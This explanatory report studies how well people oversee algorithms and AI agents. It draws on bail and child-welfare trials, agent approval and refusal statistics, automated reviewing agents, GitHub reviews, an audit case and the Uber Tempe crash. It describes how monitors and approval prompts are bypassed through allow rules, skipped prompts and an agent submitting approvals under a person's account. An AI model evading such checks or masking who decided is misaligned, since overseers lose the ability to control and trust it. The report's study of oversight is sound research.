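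From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the hearings, and the judge saw the score only in those. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone, using data from 1,891 first arrests. They counted a demand for cash bail as needless if the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. But once a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond.

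Random assignment gets around this when comparing judges with and without the score. Suppose there were 1,000 people in each group, with these invented results:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 540 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 190 | 170 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 290 |

Some of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the total number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, N, should be about the same in both. The judge demanded bail needlessly from N − 560 people without the score and from N − 540 with it, a difference of 20 whatever N is. In this example, the score leads to 20 more needless demands for bail and 20 fewer mistaken signature bonds, so the total number of errors stays the same.

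Judges agreed with the algorithm's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their error rate did not measurably change. There was also no sign that judges were good at identifying which recommendations they should override.

Judging the score alone is harder, because no group of arrestees had their bail decided by the score. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of them. In 195 of those, the judge chose a signature bond where the formula recommended bail, so the court records show what the person then did. The outcome is unknown only in the other 89, where the judge demanded bail and the formula recommended a signature bond. The researchers considered the best and worst possible outcomes in such cases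 to obtain a range for the difference between the judge and the score.

The range was narrow enough to show that automatically following the score would have led to substantially more needless demands for bail, but mistaken signature bonds showed no clear difference. Llama 3, a language model the researchers used to decide the same cases, also made harsher decisions than the judges.

Judges therefore improved on the score, but they did equally well without it. A study that compared the score alone with judges who saw it, and left out judges who didn't, would have found that review worked but missed that the county gained nothing from using the score.

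These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, covers outcomes for arrestees instead of errors. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, judges gave signature bonds in 45% of cases when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But among all arrestees, 28% committed a new crime when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain.

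Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes.

### Judges who override a score

Unlike the judges in Dane County, most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did worse than the algorithm advising them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in the city. The algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges could override it. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

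A judge who releases fewer people will normally see less misconduct among them, regardless of skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. To do this, they had to estimate how the defendants a judge had detained would have behaved if released.

The researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random within a shift. Suppose some judges release 80% of a low-risk group, and 12% of those released miss court or face a new arrest, while for judges who release 90%, the figure is 13%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The estimate depends on how the researchers extend the trend, but several methods gave similar results.

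On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar levels of risk. They had similar experience and political affiliations, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court therefore could not have identified them from their override rates or from most of the information in their CVs.

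The stronger judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

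The results probably differ from Dane County's for two reasons. First, the city had developed its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct well, unlike Dane County's. Second, the studies handled strictness differently. Dane County's formula recommended bail more often than the judges demanded it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the recommendations as they stood, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. In signal detection terms, the Dane County comparison mixes sensitivity with the threshold, while the other compares sensitivity alone. A more lenient formula based on the same score might have done better in Dane County.

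### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

The best evidence that ordinary staff can resist a system's mistakes comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score risk from 1 to 20. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been.

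The screeners took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they chose to investigate 58% of the cases that it would have put in its highest-risk category, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But their decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They were about as likely to investigate the most serious cases when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

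Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where the tool labelled cases as mandatory to investigate. Closing one of these cases required a supervisor's approval, but screeners still closed 34% of all cases with the label and 43% of those that should not have had it. The difference shows that they had some ability to recognise a mistaken label, though they followed most of the mistaken ones.

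Later outcomes support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. The researchers could not make this comparison for cases that screeners closed, because nobody investigated them.

Screeners had information that the fault did not affect. They heard the caller's account, which the tool never received, and could look up hundreds of facts about the family in the county's records. If the tool counted a parent's earlier cases as zero, the correct history was still in the database. Screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff hired later might not have this skill.

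The tool showed screeners only a number, not the inputs used to calculate it. Showing the inputs might have helped them notice the fault sooner, or it might have led them to trust the summary and stop looking at the original records.

The study does not show that screeners knew the scores were wrong. They may have reached their own view from the call and given the score little weight, which would produce much the same pattern. This hardly matters for correction, because the children at risk still got an investigation, but it matters more for finding faults, since screeners who work around a bad score don't necessarily report it. Most of the errors were mild, and the study measures them against the tool's corrected score, which is only a prediction. The study has no estimate of results with the tool alone, so it can't show whether screeners also rejected many good scores.

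Still, the hotline case is strong evidence that people don't always rubber-stamp what a machine tells them. The screeners were experienced staff making serious decisions about real children, and nobody had planted the errors. Green's argument that people oversee algorithms badly holds for many of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the hotline shows that it doesn't hold everywhere.

Access to separate information seems to explain much of the difference. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants knew nothing about applicants that the discriminatory AI didn't. Recchia's participants could search the internet, but mostly didn't understand the subjects well enough to find the decisive fact. The bail judges had extra information, which a tenth of them used well and most used badly. Reviewers therefore probably need separate information to review usefully, but having it isn't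 enough.

### Changes to the review task

Making people commit to a judgment before they see the system's advice keeps them from adopting it without first forming their own view, and it records what they would have decided alone. Recchia and colleagues had all their participants do this, but the participants still drifted towards GPT-4's wrong answers. No group skipped the step, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little. It probably helps more when the first judgment draws on real knowledge, as the hotline screeners' would have done, than when it is a guess.

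The drawback is that someone has to do at least part of the work twice. In this experiment, research took far longer than the initial estimates. At 20 minutes a question, the participants spent about 1,700 hours on it in total and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. To make a full judgment before seeing an agent's work, a reviewer would have to work out the task by hand. A quicker option is to have the reviewer supply one relevant fact. Before the developer at the shop sees the deletion command, the software could ask how many test accounts they expect it to match. If they had just typed "200", they would find it hard to overlook 9,200 matches.

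In an earlier experiment with 192 participants, Recchia and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both possible answers. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped, but people who saw them were still less accurate than the model alone.

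Dividing the work looks more promising. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, relative both to people working alone and to whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. The shop could have a developer write the rule for identifying test accounts and the agent apply it. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the better results. Dividing the work also means that people no longer review the parts they hand over.

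Vaccaro and colleagues report that AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but not with larger gains over whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations may help people use good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

Organisations can also control when people see the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that showing Dane County's judges the score only for arrestees with several serious risk factors would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. This would be easy to do, since most hearings would go ahead without the score.

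Pressure to follow a system's advice is more likely to change decisions than to improve them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended, but misconduct hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that an explicit recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change how risky certain decisions are for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows one is easier to defend if things go wrong. The wording of an agent's approval prompt could similarly affect a developer's decisions, even if it gives the developer no new information.

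The bail judges differed so much that choosing better reviewers could help more than any of these changes. But Angelova and colleagues had three and a half years of records, with an average of about 600 cases per judge, and few organisations will have that much evidence about each person who supervises an agent.

### From single recommendations to long runs of actions

The finding about separate information probably applies well to agents. If the shop's developer asks the agent what to check before approving the deletion, the agent may suggest confirming that none of the accounts has an order. The developer checks, finds none, and becomes more confident in a command that will delete 9,000 customers. This is the same failure as with GPT-4's lists of questions, because the agent's misunderstanding also shapes the check.

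The accuracy figures from these trials apply poorly to supervising agents. A bail judge or a hotline screener considers one case with a few possible decisions and sees the whole question. A person supervising an agent may join at step 60, when the command on the screen correctly carries out a mistaken rule from step 12. In Recchia's experiment, one in four answers was wrong, and participants had 20 minutes for each. At approval prompts, mistakes are rarer and people spend far less time, so they are even more tempted to accept what they don't understand.

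Long runs also give reviewers more chances to catch a mistake. A reviewer who misses the rule at step 12 may notice the number of accounts at step 60. Trials of single recommendations, like the experiments with agents, leave out this later correction, so they could underestimate how much harm people prevent over a whole task.

A three-way trial for agents would need to randomize whole tasks, not single actions. The Dane County analysis assumes that whether a judge sees the score in one case doesn't affect the next, and the researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible. The assumption clearly fails within an agent's run, because refusing one action changes what the agent does next. Researchers could randomly assign each task to a developer alone, the agent alone, or the agent with a reviewer, then compare the finished files and records, the time spent and any damage that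 remains.

In such a trial, researchers could often run a refused command on a copy of the database to find out whether the refusal prevented harm or blocked useful work. This is an advantage over studies in the courts, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Testing on a copy fails for actions such as e-mails and payments, whose effects depend on how people outside the system respond.

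## What usage records show, and which figures mislead

Companies that make agents already record what their users approve, refuse and interrupt. These records come from real work with real stakes, which most of the experiments lacked. But nobody has labelled the recorded actions as mistaken or acceptable, so the records show how often users override an agent but not what share of its mistakes they catch.

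### Approvals, refusals and skipped prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may be approving actions without looking, but the 97% rate can't establish that, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when mistakes are rare.

The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that users don't simply accept whatever the agent proposes. But a rejected plan need not contain a mistake, since the user may still be working out what they want. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan is also written in ordinary words and presented before the agent has changed anything.

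Many actions never produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. If the developer at the online shop had such a rule, the agent could delete the 9,200 accounts with a Python script without a prompt. The approval rate would not change, because it counts only prompts that people see.

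OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff, who use its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. OpenAI now lets a second AI agent give that approval. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

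OpenAI tested whether the reviewing agent blocked too much by running it on actions that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. The test counts every user approval as correct, so a reviewing agent would score lower for refusing any harmful actions that users had approved out of habit.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar automated check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They don't say how often people approve actions themselves.

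| What happened | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users refused | Action prompts | 3% |
| Claude Code users refused | Plans | 39% |
| Codex's reviewing agent refused | Actions outside the sandbox | 1% |
| Codex's reviewing agent refused | All actions | 0.07% |
| Cursor's automated check blocked an action | Actions it reviewed | 4% |
| Cursor interrupted the user | Chats | 7% |

These rates can't be used to rank the three products. The two Codex rates are based on the same seven refusals. Cursor's check may be stricter than OpenAI's, or Cursor may let more harmless actions through without checking them, so that the actions it does check are riskier.

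### What experienced users do differently

People change how they supervise an agent as they use it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

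That is plausible, but part of the increase could come from switching off the approval prompts. Someone who is asked to approve each action can object by refusing. Without the prompts, they can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if people objected no more often.

Experienced users also differ from new ones in more than experience. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

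Many interruptions don't correct a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. Like the 97% approval rate, this figure is not alarming by itself, since most steps may have needed no correction.

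The same study looked at about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Claude made these judgments from the text around each action, and when Anthropic checked a sample, it found that Claude had sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and for those, people have to rely almost entirely on stopping mistakes beforehand.

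*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A count of interruptions would miss most of these objections. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The two samples differ in users, tasks and dates, so neither result is likely to hold for Claude Code in general.

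Baumann and colleagues also compared what users accepted with the quality of the code. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that users saved to the project, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% in sessions where person and agent wrote the code together. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in the joint sessions. Users pushed back about equally often in both. Judging quality by acceptance would therefore have favored the less secure code, and measuring pushback would not have revealed the problem. The comparison doesn't prove that closer involvement made the code safer, because an automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities and users may leave different kinds of projects to the agent than they work on jointly.

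### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring results, because it counts harm instead of clicks. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, which could also reflect who chose that mode, which sessions Anthropic's systems flagged, and how well a model graded them.

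Auto mode was still optional at the time. Besides keeping manual approval for riskier work, the people who turned it on may have been more skilled than average, which would also make auto mode look safer than it is. But they may have used it for long tasks that gave the agent more chances to do harm, which would hide some of its benefit. The sample also covers only accounts that let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so it probably leaves out many companies with sensitive systems.

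A more basic difficulty is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the full figures looked like this:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 96 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

With these invented numbers, auto mode has the lower percentage but 50% more harmful sessions. This could happen if Anthropic's systems also flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous action in time. If they flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share was flagged in each mode. If each mode had 200 flagged sessions, the gap between the percentages could just about be due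 to chance, but with 2,000 each, that would be very unlikely.

The grading model rated how severe each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second rating is difficult for models. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of auto mode had allowed, the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. If the grading model tends to make the same mistake, it will miss some of the harm that auto mode let through, making auto mode look safer than it is.

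The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on where the company drew the line for serious harm. But selection could still explain it. The planted-command experiment is better evidence for auto mode because the testers and the automated check judged the same commands.

Anthropic could improve the comparison by using the change of 14 August, when auto mode became the default on other plans but business customers on the Enterprise plan still had to turn it on. It could compare harm per session before and after that date, both on the Enterprise plan and on the plans where the default changed. This would remove much of the selection, because the change switched the mode for many users who had not chosen it.

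### Reviews recorded on GitHub

Public software projects keep records that anyone can study. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a pull request is a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. That leaves about 16% with a recorded review involving a person.

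Much of this apparent collapse in human review reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The content of people's comments differed more, with about 26% of those on agents' work being instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on other people's work. Many of the remaining comments were little more than "thanks" or "looks good to me", so a comment from a person doesn't establish that they evaluated the code.

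A missing review is also hard to interpret. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, about three times the rate for people's pull requests. But a developer may have read the code in their own editor before opening the request. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that usually only one developer reviewed or modified the agent's work, so a second person was unlikely to catch what that developer missed.

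### How people oversee agents at work

Researchers have to ask or watch people to find out what they do during a review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work.

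This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of experienced users who actively monitor their agents, though both could be partly right. Some of the developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and Anthropic's users also often interrupted when the agent was slow or stuck. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which left little to watch. People who now leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

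The developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work: they took its plan as an account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would record this as a complete review. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

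Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers need these shortcuts because there is more material than anyone can read. That seems right for a prototype that nobody will depend on. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of what shortcuts exist than of how common they are.

Reviewers can also find an agent's answer correct and still miss a mistake in how the agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer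 fell within the accepted margin, and researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one. An agent that overlooks this shifts every label by one frame, and the output still looks right. The lead researcher had a quick check for such analyses, a graph on which the left and right legs should move alternately. The graph shows whether the agent has plotted the right data, but the legs would still alternate if every label were one frame late.

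A complete record of what agents did can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, and anyone who wanted to know how they reached the answer would have had to read them. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or false.

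### Whether using agents wears down the skill to oversee them

Shortcuts matter more if people also lose the ability to review thoroughly, which Mitchell and colleagues argue may happen. Catching an agent's mistakes takes knowledge of the subject, a sense of what looks abnormal and the habit of looking for evidence. People maintain these skills by doing the work, so they lose practice when an agent takes it over. On this argument, the longer people rely on agents, the worse they become at overseeing them, and beginners may never acquire the skills.

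Bainbridge made this point about plant operators, and Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on people's responses. If worn-down reviewers approve bad work and those approvals become training data, the next model learns to produce more bad work.

The evidence for the argument is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking among AI users, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Most of this research did not test people who supervise agents, and reduced connectivity while writing an essay does not establish that someone will catch fewer errors months later.

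The premise that knowledge matters has better support. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, among those that ran into visible trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4% ended in a success that could be confirmed from the record when the user was a novice at the task, compared with 15% when the user was an expert. This is one of the few findings from usage records about recovery from mistakes, though it leaves out silent defects. It probably overstates the benefit of expertise, because a model judged each user's expertise from the same conversation, partly by whether the user corrected the agent. It also compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone's skill declined.

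Dissanayake and colleagues found no measurable effect of experience with agents, but with 36 participants they could easily have missed a moderate one. A direct test would give the same reviewers comparable sets of known errors several months apart, and randomly assign some of the reviewers to keep doing part of the work by hand. The reviewers should be rested each time so that fatigue isn't mistaken for lost skill, which takes practice to rebuild. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, which mainly helps with fatigue, and preserving their skills in the subject.

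### Common indicators and what they leave out

Organisations tend to judge review by figures they can collect without having a set of known errors to test it against. All of the figures below can look good even when nobody is correcting the agent's mistakes.

| Indicator | What it records | How it can look good while nothing is corrected | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | How often a review took place | Reviewers approve everything, or software submits the approvals | The catch rate on known errors, and a record of who decided |
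| Approval rate | The share of prompts or outputs that reviewers accept | Managers take a high rate as proof that the agent is reliable | The error rate in a random sample of approved actions, and the share of actions that produced no prompt |
| Override rate | The share of actions or recommendations that reviewers reject or change | Reviewers reject acceptable actions and miss the mistakes | The catch rate and the false-alarm rate |
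| Review time | The time from opening an item to deciding on it | The item stays open while the reviewer does something else, or the reviewer spends the time on checks that cannot expose the mistake | What the reviewer checked, and the catch rate for short and long reviews |
| Interruptions | How often people stop the agent during its work | People stop it because it is slow or because they have changed their minds | The reason for each interruption, and the state of the files or records afterwards |
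| Reviewer confidence | How sure reviewers feel | They feel just as sure about the mistakes they missed | Whether each judgment was correct |
| Presence of explanations | Whether the system gave reasons for its output | The explanation repeats the agent's misunderstanding and reassures the reviewer | Catch and false-alarm rates with and without the explanation |

The override rate can rank reviewers in the wrong order, as in the two-reviewer example. It is still the most tempting of these figures to use because it seems to record corrections directly.

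The indicators are still useful for finding reviews that cannot have been real, such as an approval of 500 lines of code after four seconds. A sudden change is also worth investigating. If the average time per approval at the shop fell from 20 seconds to 2 after a busy month, the managers would have good reason to test the reviewers with known errors.

### What happens when indicators become targets

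An indicator becomes less informative once people have to meet a target for it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose the shop's managers notice that developers who spend longer on each command catch more mistakes, so they require at least 30 seconds per approval. The careful developers were already taking that long, and the others now leave the prompt open for 30 seconds before clicking. The average review time rises, but the catch rate doesn't change, and the managers can no longer use review time to tell who is careful.

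People can also distort a measure without meaning to cheat. If managers asked developers to reject 5% of commands, a conscientious developer might start refusing harmless commands that looked slightly unusual. Those false alarms would count toward the target.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a safer target than review time, because it is much easier to let a clock run than to find a well-hidden error. But this measure also fails if reviewers learn what the planted errors look like and search only for those.

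Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot judge an organisation's work directly, because there is too much of it or they lack the expertise, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling the work. Power argued that organisations respond by making themselves auditable, which means producing records that auditors can verify. An audit can then reassure everyone about the quality of the work even though nobody has examined it.

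*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds software for credit analysis. While preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how it protects clients' data, the company decided to show the auditors that someone other than the author had approved every change to its product. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main version, excluding routine updates by bots, had such an approval. But for 71 of them, the only approvals were ones an AI agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the company's technical lead. Sometimes the agent passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals by Manji, who kept no separate record of which were which.

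An auditor who checked only the approvals would have found full compliance, but could not have said whether a person had decided on more than a quarter of the changes. Manji's own check of the procedure was still useful. It looked for an approval and a passed test for the exact version merged, and over a slightly longer period it found 24 changes that did not have both. The causes included someone switching off the rule and a script recording failed tests as passed.

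Manji recommends recording who made a decision separately from whose account submitted it, and keeping agents away from credentials that let them change the controls they work under. The company's two engineers both said their reviews had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them. An approval record has no field for whether a reviewer did this.

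## What incident reports and inquiries show

Usage records cover many actions but show little about what happened after any one mistake. An investigator can trace a single mistake from its cause to the damage and find where correction failed. Each step of correction (noticing, judging, acting in time and repairing) has failed in at least one well-documented case. Two of these cases involve older automation, a self-driving car and a program for sorting insurance claims, but both left detailed evidence of what the human reviewers did.

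### Noticing: the Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these times:

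| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The system first detects Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car before it reached her |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the response to the driver |
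| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 | The driver begins to steer away |

The system classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to apply emergency braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The system relied on the driver in those situations, but by then nobody could have stopped the car in time.

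Slowing the car might still have given Herzberg time to get out of its way. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of her walk across the road. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, starting 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 of them, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had switched this braking off during self-driving, partly because its own radar could interfere with Volvo's.

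The driver therefore had to notice the danger unprompted. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a different phone and that she was looking at a work messaging program, but in both accounts she was looking away from the road.

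Uber had good reason to expect this. From April 2017 to February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, although supervisors seldom looked at the camera recordings unless someone had reported a problem. About five months before the crash, it removed the second employee from each car and gave that person's note-taking to the driver. The driver in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative and didn't show that she watched the road.

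When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. The camera lets the company measure attention directly, although a driver can look at the road and still miss what is on it.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had only limited control over it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because it protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

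One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room did not directly display the cooling water level, so the operators had inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error and mentioned the design of the control room only far down in their stories.

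Elish doesn't think a moral crumple zone always forms. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its operators could tell that it had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, when few people know the cause.

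The aftermath of the Uber crash fits this well. Elish recounts that within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A year later Polk (2019), an Arizona prosecutor, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, which never faced criminal charges, and sent the driver's case back for further review. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

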